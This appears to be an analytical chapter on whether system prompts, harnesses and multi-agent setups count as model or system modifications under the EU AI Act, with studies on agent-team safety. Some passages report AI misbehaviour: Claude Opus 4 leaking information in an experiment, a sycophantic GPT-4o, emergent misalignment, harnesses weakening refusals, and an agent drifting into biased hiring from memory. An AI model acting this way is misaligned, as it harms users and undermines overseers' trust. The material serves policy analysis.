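*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how errors spread with nine models, five agent structures and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis and programming. Its "error amplification" factor was 17.2 when agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers, and 4.4 when an orchestrator checked the work. This factor estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures. The share of tasks that failed rose only by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. For separate agents, average success fell from 46.6% to 37.0%. The study measured ability, so its relevance to refusals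 is indirect.

### Structures that make a team safer

Some structures reduce risk, as the reviewing agent did in Huyut's simulated bank. In Hagag and colleagues' browser tests, a planner with one executor completed half as many harmful tasks as the single agent, and four specialist agents that all communicated with each other also completed fewer. Both reductions are small enough to be due to chance, and both multi-agent teams also completed fewer harmless tasks.

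A reviewer or supervisor can also make things worse. In the MAEBE experiment, a supervisor that tried to get the agents to agree did not reliably move them towards its own way of reasoning. When Erisken and colleagues told the supervisor to talk the agents out of their first answers, the share of answers attributed to peer pressure rose from 28.5% to 43.9%. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the other agents may share their blind spots, so Reid and colleagues recommend mixing models. Mixing models isn't a complete fix, since the AI Village agents already came from several companies.

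Hagag and colleagues got mixed results from letting every agent see the full history, an apparent remedy for fragmented tasks. On the browser tasks with four specialist agents, shared memory lowered the rate at which GPT-5.4 completed harmful tasks from 3% to 1%, but raised the rate for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 35% to 45%.

Kim and colleagues estimate that teams of agents used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance, and about 3.9 times as many with an orchestrator that checked the agents' work. That orchestrator improved average scores by 81% in financial analysis, where agents could research different questions in parallel, but halved them in a planning game where each step depended on the last. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) reviews evidence that automatically designed teams gained at most 6.6 points on one task, at two to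 five times the cost. A firm that adds agents for safety may therefore spend much more on a product that works less well.

Other safeguards rely less on the agents' judgement. Reid and colleagues recommend replacing free text with forms, so that the booking agent stops and asks if the field for the departure airport is empty. They also recommend giving each agent only the permissions its subtask requires, and checking authority again before every sensitive action. The chemical firm could let one agent read web pages without access to the ordering system, and have ordinary code reject any order that a person has not approved. Orders would then take longer and staff would have more work, which may lead them to approve requests without reading them.

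Most of these recommendations rest on engineering experience and smaller studies, and Hagag and colleagues did not test dedicated monitors or policy checks. Separated permissions can block an action even if every agent in the team has missed the danger. They protect much less when the harmful product is text the agents are allowed to write, such as the reactions in Lee and colleagues' chemistry tests.

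## Is a new prompt or harness a modification of the model under the EU AI Act?

The chemical firm built four products on one licensed model without changing its weights. If one of its changes counts as a significant modification of the model, the firm becomes the provider of a GPAI model. It would then have to document the change and, if the model is among the most advanced, assess its risks, test it against attacks and report serious incidents. Endal and colleagues put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue. Under the European Commission's current guidance, the firm has almost certainly not become a model provider, but the guidance does not explicitly rule this out.

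### What the recitals leave open

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's briefing, says the Act does not settle which modifications create a new general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, or who then has to comply. The most relevant text is in two recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals impose no duties.

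*Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* (ai-act-law.eu) separates models from AI systems for legal certainty. It defines a model by its functional characteristics, above all generality, and adds that models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models". Under *Recital 109*, when someone modifies or fine-tunes a model, their duties should cover only that change, for example by adding to the existing technical documentation, "including new training data sources".

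Both recitals mention modifying alongside fine-tuning, so a modification can be something other than fine-tuning. A prompt may still not count, because "modified" may refer only to changes such as pruning a model (deleting some of its weights), merging it with another or storing its weights at lower precision.

Recital 109 doesn't clearly state that the modifier becomes a provider, either. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg reject the reading that only the original provider ever has model duties. On that reading, a company could retrain a leading model on posts from a hate forum and release the result, and nobody would have a duty to assess its risks. They accept that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

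### The one-third threshold

The European Commission tried to fill the gap with its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which it approved in July 2025 and formally adopted that November. The guidelines do not bind anyone outside the Commission, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its power to fine model providers began on 2 August 2026.

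Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is a risk that is specific to the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on those models. The Act presumes that a model is one of the most advanced if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer).

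The Commission uses training compute as an indicator of significant change:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a fixed threshold, which is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for any other model. The April 2025 draft set the second threshold about ten times lower, at roughly $3\times10^{21}$ FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*.

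The test and the threshold are in paragraphs 59 to 64 of the adopted text. (The copy published in July 2025 numbers them 62 to 67, although its own cross-references use the lower numbers.) The Commission expects a model modified with this much compute to change significantly, and expects the modifier to have used a lot of data, which is relevant to the duties on copyright and training data. For models with systemic risk, it adds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a modification will change the risk.

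None of these paragraphs mentions system prompts, tools, harnesses or agents. The Commission's closest remark is that modifications "typically involve training the model on some amount of additional data". The word "typically" allows for other kinds of modification, but the Commission gives no example. It also acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

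The European Commission's *General FAQ* takes a stricter position. It states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. This treats the threshold almost as a rule, whereas the guidelines treat it as an indicator. A firm that relied on the FAQ would check only the threshold, although the guidelines still call for a case-by-case assessment.

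The European Commission has promised to review its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) as soon as experience or technology makes it necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them. It had apparently done neither as of May 2026, when the download page listed only the July 2025 text.

### What the threshold means for a prompt

Suppose the chemical firm's licensed model took $3\times10^{25}$ FLOP to train, which puts the threshold at $10^{25}$. Suppose also that the model uses $2\times10^{11}$ parameters for each token. The Commission's annex gives a common approximation for the compute needed to train a model with $P$ parameters on $D$ tokens:

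$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6PD$$

About a third of this goes into running the model forwards to produce an output, and the rest into working out how to adjust the weights. An automatic prompt search, such as GEPA, only runs the model forwards, so it needs about $2PD$. (The guidelines do not include this second formula, but engineers use it widely.) A search over $10^8$ tokens would allow roughly GEPA's average of 3,936 attempts if each took 25,000 tokens, and it would use

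$$2 \times (2\times10^{11}) \times 10^8 = 4\times10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}$$

| Change | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | none | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic prompt search | $10^8$ | $4\times10^{19}$ | 1/250,000 |
| Small fine-tuning run | $10^7$ | $1.2\times10^{19}$ | about 1/830,000 |
| Fine-tuning run that just reaches the threshold | $8.3\times10^{12}$ | $10^{25}$ | 1 |

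If the AI company kept its training compute secret and the firm had to use the fixed threshold, the prompt search would still fall short of it by a factor of more than 80,000. More generally, a third of $6PD$ is $2PD$, so a prompt search could reach the threshold only by processing as many tokens as the model saw in its entire training, which is about 25 trillion for this model.

The compute used for the prompt search may not count at all. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and a prompt search updates no parameters. For a model with systemic risk, like this one, providers should generally include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including forward runs that generate private training data. This broader definition still concerns compute "used to train the model", and a prompt search does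 not train the model, though one could argue that it contributes to capabilities.

It would be a mistake to read too much into the threshold, because a small fine-tuning run (third row of the table) falls short of it by even more than the prompt search does, although it changes the weights. Hacker and Holweg point out that even minimal fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, the effect that made a model trained on insecure code praise Nazis. In practice, the threshold therefore separates a few enormous training runs from nearly everything else customers do to a model, rather than retraining from prompting. The guidelines also leave open whether a series of smaller modifications counts together toward the threshold.

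### When the original provider makes the change

The threshold applies only to companies other than the model's provider. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model.

Under this rule, GPT-4o would have remained the same model after OpenAI retrained it in April 2025 and made it sycophantic. xAI did not create a new model either when it changed Grok's prompt. Even retraining by the original provider doesn't produce a new model, so whether that provider's prompt change counts as a modification doesn't affect whether there is a new one. The provider's duties still continue throughout the model's lifecycle.

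In the Commission's earlier working documents, the one-third threshold also applied to the original provider, and a change above it produced a distinct model. The final text limits the threshold to downstream actors, according to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). As a result, the same training run can create a new model if a customer performs it but not if the provider does.

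It is not always obvious whether the provider or the customer has modified a model. If a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the provider's online service, the customer chooses the data but the provider keeps the weights. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who the modifier is. The chemical firm does not control the weights of its licensed model, and writing a system prompt does not change that.

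### Arguments for and against a model change

The first argument for including prompts and harnesses is that the compute threshold is only "indicative". The governing test concerns effects, so a firm can stay far below the threshold and still cause a significant change. The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

Opponents can reply that effects determine whether a modification is significant, but not whether anyone has modified the model. A heavy load lengthens a lorry's braking distance, but loading the lorry does not modify it. This reply depends on seeing the model as a fixed object, like the lorry. The Act defines a GPAI model by what it displays and can do, which gives supporters of inclusion a textual but not conclusive answer.

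Their second argument is that changes requiring no training can greatly alter risk. For example, in chemistry tests by Lee and colleagues, most harnesses made GPT-5.5 far easier to attack. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* warns that companies that modify a model can add capabilities or compromise its safety features, and so make rules on the original developer ineffective.

The wording of the test makes it hard to treat a loss of refusals as a modification. A model that refuses less has not necessarily gained a capability, since it may have had the relevant chemistry knowledge all along. The loss would therefore have to count as a change in systemic risk, which requires danger on a large scale. An assistant on one chemical firm's website would rarely meet that requirement, but an agent with millions of users might. A harness that makes a model more capable fits the test more easily,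 because "capabilities" is one of its three terms.

The Commission accepts that tools affect what a model can do. Elsewhere in the guidelines, it advises providers who want to show that their model is not among the most advanced to report its "expected tool use". But this also supports the view that adding tools does not modify the model. If the original provider has to take expected tools into account, a customer who adds them is using the model as expected. The Commission put systemic-risk duties on modifiers because the original provider could not foresee the new risk. Every provider can foresee that customers will write prompts and connect tools, but the chemistry results show that it cannot easily foresee the effect of a particular harness.

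The main argument against counting a new prompt or harness as a modification of the model is that the Act treats models and systems separately. Under Recital 97, a model becomes part of a system when someone adds further components, and prompts, tools and orchestration look like such components. The European Commission takes the same approach to agents, explaining on its AI Act Service Desk that they are not a separate legal category because the definitions of system and model already cover them. In the guidelines, it writes that a downstream actor may modify a model "with or without integrating it into an AI system", so building a product around a model is not in itself a modification.

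This separation can leave a gap. Hacker and Holweg explain that the provider of a system that is neither high-risk nor prohibited has few duties under the Act beyond transparency. The chemical firm's team of agents could help a poisoner much more readily than the bare model would, yet the firm might be subject to neither the model rules nor the stricter system rules. A court can consider the Act's protective purpose when the text is ambiguous. Still, the gap is more a reason to criticise the law than to think it already covers prompts.

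Opponents also rely on the references to training in the recital and the guidelines. The terms "typically" and "for example" weaken this argument because they don't exclude other modifications. The duties placed on downstream modifiers support the opponents' position better. A modifier has to apply a copyright policy to the data used for the modification and publish a summary of its training content, but a firm that wrote a prompt would usually have nothing to put in the summary. If the model carried systemic risk, the firm would also have to provide cybersecurity for a model and hardware that someone else holds.

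Finally, counting prompts as modifications could turn millions of customers into model providers, because every business with a customized chatbot has written a system prompt. That would be hard to reconcile with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 109*, which calls for duties proportionate to the type of provider. Supporters can reply that only significant changes count, so nearly all customers would remain exempt. But a customer often cannot tell whether a change is significant without testing it, and testing is a large part of the burden.

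The significance filter would also catch the wrong products. The chemical firm's first assistant discusses only orders, deliveries and safe handling, so its cautious prompt sharply narrows the range of tasks it will perform. If prompted behaviour counts as the model's behaviour, this narrowing is a large change in generality, and the firm would have become a model provider by making its product safer. Counting only changes for the worse would avoid this result, but the Commission's test is not limited to them.

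Under the Act's current text, the argument that a new system prompt does not modify the model is stronger than the argument that it does. The two sides are more evenly balanced for a harness that adds substantial new abilities and reaches a great many people, because it could meet the effects test in substance if a court accepted that the harness had changed the model.

### Hacker and Holweg's exception for dangerous prompts

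Hacker and Holweg, a law professor and a professor of operations management, defend a position between these two. Writing about the Commission's draft, they consider three approaches. Regulators could treat every fine-tuning run as potentially substantial until tests show otherwise, but this would be hard on small firms. Regulators could rely on compute alone, but this would miss small changes with large effects. Hacker and Holweg prefer the third approach, which keeps the compute threshold and adds "consequence scanning", a structured but fairly simple check for major new risks. Under their proposal, exceeding the threshold or finding such a risk is normally enough to make the modifier a provider.

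They apply this test to the common ways of adapting a model.

| Change | Usual result | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling settings, output filters | Insubstantial | A material new risk |
| System prompt | Insubstantial | An instruction to produce hate speech, deception or privacy violations |
| Retrieved documents | Insubstantial | Potentially catastrophic material, such as files from a nuclear oversight agency |
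| Custom chatbot with its own instructions and memory | Insubstantial | A design that elicits harm, such as posing as a doctor without safeguards |
| Minor fine-tuning | Insubstantial | Data containing bias or extreme content |
| Extensive fine-tuning, or reinforcement learning from feedback | Substantial | Strong evidence that the risks have stayed the same |
| Removing refusals by changing the weights | Substantial | |
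| Training a smaller model to imitate a larger one | A new model | |

Their proposal has the advantage of covering prompts written to cause serious harm without covering ordinary ones, but it is less clear that their reasoning is consistent. They write that a substantial modification generally requires changed weights, but also that any change with a significant effect on the model's risk profile should count. The exception for dangerous prompts depends on the second statement. Its legal basis is an analogy with Article 25, which covers changes to high-risk systems, and Endal and colleagues consider it an open question whether that article's logic extends to GPAI models.

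A quick scan could also miss the prompts that matter. The chemical firm's second prompt asks for full technical detail and no warnings, but contains no harmful instruction. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 leaked far more often under a goal that did not mention leaking. A scan limited to reading the prompt would probably have passed both. Their list has no separate entry for agents or harnesses, which have some of the largest measured effects on refusals.

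### A study for the Commission's research centre

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), a study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, is more definite. In it, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues propose ways to decide whether a changed model is a new one by comparing its behaviour with the original's. They write that some "system-level techniques do not directly modify the underlying model", even if they improve its performance. They list better prompts, scaffolding, tool use and different sampling methods among these techniques, and even steering, in which software adjusts the model's internal numbers while it runs.

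They count fine-tuning, pruning, storing weights at lower precision, and unlearning (removing particular information from a model) as modifications of the model. They treat memory as input, so when ChatGPT remembers facts about a user, the model receives different text but remains the same, although the change may count as adapting the AI system.

This is correct as a statement about engineering, because none of these techniques alters the stored weights, but it doesn't settle the legal question. Pacchiardi and colleagues are outside experts whose views are not the Commission's, and they leave open how far an assessment should include system-level components. Oddly, they would judge a retrained model by how much its behaviour has changed, but their approach would exclude a harness from that comparison even if it changed behaviour far more.

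### How two companies classified themselves

The two companies that Endal and colleagues describe both concluded they were not GPAI model providers, but for different reasons. The IT company, which sold chatbots based on GPT-4, had changed only prompts and retrieved documents. It reasoned that such limited modifications did not significantly change the model's risk. It had also excluded high-risk uses through its usage policy and technical restrictions, so it did not consider itself the provider of a high-risk system. After taking advice from the compliance company Trail, it still decided to keep technical documentation of its system.

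Unique AI, whose platform lets banks and insurers build agents, obtained an opinion from the law firm Walder Wyss. The company based its argument on its methods, saying that its platform does not alter the original language model and that it does not train on its clients' data. It classified itself as a distributor, a role with lighter duties than a provider's, for the set-up most of its clients choose, in which it hosts the software for each client separately.

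If a new prompt made the IT company's chatbots much more dangerous, its reason for being exempt would no longer apply, but Unique AI's still would, because the weights would be unchanged. Both companies concluded that they were exempt, but their reasoning falls on opposite sides of the dispute over effects. Neither case is a precedent, because both are the companies' own assessments, made with paid advisers, and one of the writers who report them works for Trail.

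Endal and colleagues offer other firms two approaches. A cautious firm treats every adaptation as a possible trigger and documents it, even where the law may not require this. A more pragmatic firm accepts model duties only if it meets the compute threshold or clearly alters the model's behaviour, generality or risk. The pragmatic approach saves work but may be harder to defend if a regulator objects. For a prompt or a harness, the cautious approach mostly means keeping records that a competent developer would want anyway.

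The IT company had also worried about selling the platform under its own name. Hacker and Holweg think that branding alone can make a company a model provider, by analogy with the rule for high-risk systems. In their example, a firm that offers its staff a GPT-4 product becomes the model's provider if it calls the product "PromptCompany-GPT", but not if it calls it "UnicornGPT". The Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise, because under them an AI company that has already supplied its model on the EU market remains the model's provider. A customer that builds the model into a product and sells it may be the provider of an AI system.

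## Can it be a substantial modification of the AI system instead?

The chemical firm's new prompt may leave the licensed model legally unchanged, but it does change the product the firm built on it. The AI Act has a separate test for changes to products, called "substantial modification". The test does not refer to weights, training or compute, so a new prompt or harness can meet it. However, it covers only AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the firm's assistant is not one of them.

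A system is high-risk if EU safety law already requires an outside body to check it, or to check the product it helps keep safe, as with many medical devices. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which names specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive. The list includes ranking job applicants and scoring people's credit, but not selling solvents or explaining their chemistry.

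### What the definition requires

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider has to carry out a conformity assessment. This is a documented check against the Act's requirements, which cover risk management, data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, among other things. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, sets out how the definition in Article 3(23) builds on that assessment. A change to an AI system is a substantial modification if:

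- it happens after the system has gone on the market or into service
- the provider's initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it
- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system

A provider can therefore rewrite a system prompt as often as it likes before release. Many providers also test new versions on some of their live users, and it is less clear whether those changes come before release. Schnurr explains that a regulator could treat such a test as research on the next version or as the deployment of a modified system. If the regulator treats it as deployment, the provider of a high-risk system might need a new conformity assessment.

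Read literally, the word "affects" covers improvements as well as damage, and the definition sets no minimum size for the effect. If a prompt edit lowered a high-risk hiring system's accuracy by three points, the provider would have to judge whether that mattered, because the Act gives no figure. The provider might not even notice the drop, just as Anthropic at first missed one in Claude Code. Schnurr suggests that official guidance should base the assessment on whether performance, bias, robustness or interpretability has changed significantly, if possible with numerical thresholds.

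The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, not everything the system can do. A provider that edits a system prompt without changing these documents has probably not changed the intended purpose, but the edit may still affect compliance.

The Act treats a substantially modified system as a new system that needs a new conformity assessment. This may not mean repeating every test. According to Schnurr, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, which also uses the concept of substantial modification, does not require providers to retest anything the change left unaffected.

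Under Article 25(1)(b), anyone who substantially modifies another provider's high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties, as long as the system remains high-risk. Under Article 25(1)(c), the same duties also fall on anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

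Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, in the initial assessment, and recorded them in the technical documentation. Schnurr gives learning from users' feedback as an example, and adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the risk assessment. The definition of a substantial modification has much the same effect for other systems, because it excludes any change planned in the initial assessment.

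Providers therefore have a reason to plan broadly. Before release, they can test a numerical setting across its whole range, but they cannot test every instruction a customer might write in a text box. Agrawal and colleagues found that even harmless-looking text can ruin a model's performance, so a provider can promise little about prompts it has never seen.

### Hiring tools and hospital systems

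Schnurr applies the rules to a series of invented cases.

| Change | New weights? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A company writes a prompt template that makes a general-purpose assistant rank job applicants | No | A high-risk system, with the company as its provider |
| A retailer extends a hiring system to staff promotions, feeds it personnel data and adds video analysis | Perhaps, for the video analysis | Substantial modification |
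| The retailer uses the hiring system for all vacancies, not just entry-level ones | No | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications | Yes | Unclear |
| The retailer adjusts how it scores candidates and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | No | Unclear |
| The vendor replaces the GPAI model inside the hiring system | Yes, a different model | Depends on what the assessment anticipated |
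| A vendor recalibrates one of four linked hospital systems under a plan it declared in advance | Yes | Not a substantial modification of that system |

Whether a change gives the model new weights is a poor guide to whether it creates new duties, because a prompt template creates a full set of them and recalibrating a medical model may create none.

The recruiting tool sends the assistant a job description and a batch of CVs inside the prewritten prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes a provider under Article 25(1)(c), even though it has not altered the assistant technically, because it now uses the assistant for a purpose listed in Annex III. If the chemical firm did the same with its own assistant to fill a warehouse job, one paragraph of instructions would bring it under the high-risk rules. Instructions to discuss toxic chemistry in full detail would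 not, no matter how much more dangerous they made the product.

The retailer's cut-off is a harder case. Its staff change it through a settings screen that the vendor provides, and Schnurr points out that the risks may shift although no code or training data has changed. Suppose the scores of two groups of applicants follow normal distributions with averages of 60 and 55 and a standard deviation of 10. The share of a group with average $\mu$ that clears a cut-off $c$ is

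$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{10}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a cut-off of 70, 15.9% of the first group and 6.7% of the second reach the shortlist. At 60, the shares are 50.0% and 30.9%. The second group's success rate has risen from 42% to 62% of the first group's, which looks fairer. But the gap between the groups has widened from 9 to 19 percentage points, which looks less fair. The new setting has clearly affected the system's bias, and whether it has made the bias worse depends on the measure.

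The legal question is whether the conformity assessment covered the new value, even though the vendor must have expected customers to use a setting it supplied. If the vendor assessed only a cut-off of 70, a retailer that moves it to 60 may have made a substantial modification and become the provider.

The hospital uses four systems, each from a different vendor. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B takes this estimate into account when suggesting anaesthetic doses, and system C uses it to set the alarm threshold on the ward. System D helps allocate beds, partly based on C's output. A's vendor then recalibrates its model on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people.

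But the vendors of B and C tested their systems with A's old scores. Say C watches patients more closely if their estimated risk is above 20%, and A's new version lowers one patient's estimate from 22% to 17%. C will now raise the alarm later for that patient, although nobody has changed C. Schnurr leaves open where in such a chain the modification lies and who should be responsible for it. The Act does not appear to require a third party that modifies a system even to tell the original provider.

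### When linked agents count as one system

The European Commission's draft partly answers this question for the uses listed in Annex III. If several AI systems form a larger one, and their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, the Commission would classify the combination as a single system. It would do the same for agents that coordinate through linked actions if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

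The Commission wants to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into parts. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, and a recruiter could try to claim this exemption by having one agent extract work histories, another summarise them and a third compare the summaries. Under the draft, none of the three agents would be exempt if together they shaped the decision. A part could still be exempt if it were genuinely separable and did not feed into the assessment of individual cases. Adding a human reviewer would not by itself take the system out of the high-risk class.

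This part of the draft is about classifying systems, not modifying them, but it would be odd to treat linked agents as one system when deciding whether they are high-risk and as several systems when one of them changes. If the same approach applies to both questions, a provider that gives one sub-agent a cheaper model has changed the whole system and should test all of it again. This would fit Hagag and colleagues' evidence that the structure of a team of agents affects how many harmful tasks it completes. The approach would not settle the hospital case, because medical devices are classified as high-risk under a different provision.

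### General-purpose systems have no baseline

The definition compares a changed system with the one the provider assessed. A general-purpose assistant that is not high-risk has never had a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare it with. Schnurr concludes that the rules on substantial modification do not apply to such systems in the same way. The high-risk rules become relevant to them only if their purpose changes.

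That change can be hard to identify. Suppose a company licenses a general assistant for all its employees. Personnel staff still rank candidates themselves, but some use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. At a university, lecturers use a general assistant to write sample solutions, then mark students' answers against them by hand. Both uses can arise without the organisation ever deciding to use AI for hiring or marking. Schnurr considers both cases uncertain and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems.

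An agent may serve a purpose that no human chose. If a manager asks an office agent to fill a vacancy, the agent may start screening applicants on its own initiative. Article 25(1)(c) presupposes that someone has modified the intended purpose, and Schnurr finds it poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

The European Commission's draft would close part of this gap. If a provider's terms, advertising and documentation present a system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. The system would then be high-risk from the start. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service would not prevent this if the provider's examples or marketing promoted them.

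The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts more weight on the user, who decides what to do with a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot and may therefore take on a provider's duties. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of intended purpose, which refers to the use the provider specifies. The Commission's approach fits that definition better, at least for products sold without clear limits.

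If the Commission keeps this rule, the provider of a general assistant can either accept high-risk status or consistently exclude high-risk uses. Accepting the status would give the assistant an assessed baseline, and any unplanned edit to its system prompt could then be a substantial modification. If the provider excludes high-risk uses, a customer who uses the assistant for hiring becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Exclusion can also free the original provider from its usual duty under Article 25(2) to give the new provider information and technical access. That duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

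Neither option does much about the dangers in Lee and colleagues' chemistry tests. The Commission can add uses to Annex III under certain conditions, but the list classifies systems by their intended purpose, and no company will say its product is intended for poisoning people. The Act defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, so a prompt can make misuse much easier without changing the system's classification.

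### Agents that change during use

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) use the term "runtime behavioural drift" for changes in a self-evolving agent during use. They ask where an agent's anticipated adaptation ends and a substantial modification begins. They read the Act's reference to systems that may show "adaptiveness after deployment" as including accumulated memory and learning from context, neither of which changes the weights.

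They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace its drift. *Boiling the Frog* makes a similar argument about agents that edit their own limits, but it is not independent support because Bisconti contributed to both papers.

Suppose a manager rejects three candidates who have gaps in their work history, and a recruitment agent with a memory saves a note that the company prefers unbroken careers. The agent then applies the note to every vacancy and marks down people who have taken parental leave. The provider could rely on the exception for predetermined changes only if it had planned for changes of this kind. The provider cannot foresee every note, but it can set limits in advance, for example by letting the agent remember interview times and preferred formats but not what makes a good candidate. It can also log every note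 so that people can later work out why the rankings changed.

Responsibility is also hard to assign, because Article 25(1)(b) places duties on whoever makes a substantial modification, and here no person set out to make one. The original provider would presumably remain responsible, even though the manager's decisions prompted the change.

Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, because these matter more for its legal status than its technical design does. For example, an agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while a customer-service agent with the same design is mainly subject to transparency requirements under the Act, unless it becomes part of decisions on credit or insurance.

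People can also cause drift through a series of small edits. Suppose a provider edits a hiring system's prompt ten times, and each edit lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. If the provider compares each version only with the previous one, it never sees a drop of more than half a point, even though the system is now five points less accurate than when it passed its assessment. Schnurr suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider periodically reassessing whether such updates together amount to a substantial modification, and weigh the benefit against the extra work. Providers could avoid much of the problem by comparing each new version with the one they originally assessed.

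Schnurr otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the rules, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. CERRE's members, including Apple and Microsoft, have an obvious interest in that outcome and gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the contents.

### Prompting to avoid the rules

Firms may also choose prompts over retraining for legal reasons. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines ways of complying with the Act's wording while defeating its aims. In one, the deployer of a high-risk system changes it by "prompt-tuning" (here meaning written prompts, not trained prefixes) instead of fine-tuning, then argues that the change is too slight to be substantial, even if the effect is the same.

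This is a prediction, and they give no example of a firm that has done it. They identify compliance costs as a motive, citing estimates that these could reach as much as €400,000 for some systems and models. As a precedent, they note that when the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that the rules did not cover.

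The seed producers' approach worked because the rules depended on the technique. Article 3(23) depends on what a change does, so a deployer would have a weak case if it argued that it had only written a prompt. The argument would be stronger under the significant-change test for GPAI models, which uses a compute threshold that prompting is unlikely to reach. Even for high-risk systems, though, prompting may help a firm escape attention, because there is no training run to explain and the authorities may never hear of the edit.

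Drafting the documents carefully may be a more effective way to avoid duties. Yew and colleagues expect some providers to define their systems' intended purposes narrowly, so that customers who use them for anything else become the providers. A provider that plans to make many changes itself has reason to keep the conformity assessment broad, so that more of those changes count as foreseen. In both cases, the provider's documents largely determine which later prompts count as modifications.

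### What guidance exists

Schnurr proposes that the AI Office list the kinds of change that could affect compliance. The list would include fine-tuning and other changes to the model, but also new tools, new data sources, agent scaffolding and "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities". It would also cover changes to filters, guardrails and human oversight. Schnurr would add examples of changes that do and do not qualify, as existing EU guidance on medical-device software does.

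The Commission's list of planned guidelines, reproduced in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, has separate entries for substantial modification and for responsibilities along the value chain, which Article 25 covers. In June 2026 Schnurr still described both as forthcoming, and there is no sign that the Commission has published either since.

The European Commission published its draft on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026. It had apparently not adopted a final version by early September, when its AI Act Service Desk page *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* still referred readers to the draft.

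| Question | Official guidance |
|---|---|
| When does a downstream change to a GPAI model create a new provider? | Adopted guidelines, written mainly around training |
| Is a system high-risk? | A draft |
| Do linked agents count as one system? | A paragraph in the same draft, for classification only |
| Who becomes a provider under Article 25? | A short summary in the draft; fuller guidelines promised |
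| When is a change to a high-risk system substantial? | None; guidelines promised |
| When does an agent's drift become a substantial modification? | None |

The final guidelines will not be binding either. Technical standards are also late. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists one published standard, on quality management. The others needed for high-risk systems are still in development.

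Companies have some time because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk rules. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

For older systems, a change of prompt or harness could decide whether the high-risk rules apply. Under Article 111(2), systems on the market before a cut-off date are covered only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". The European Commission's draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, the original start of the rules. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) The draft does not explain whether a system prompt is part of a system's design. A harness is easier to describe as part of the design, so a company that turned an old hiring tool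 into a team of agents would struggle to argue that the tool's design had stayed the same.

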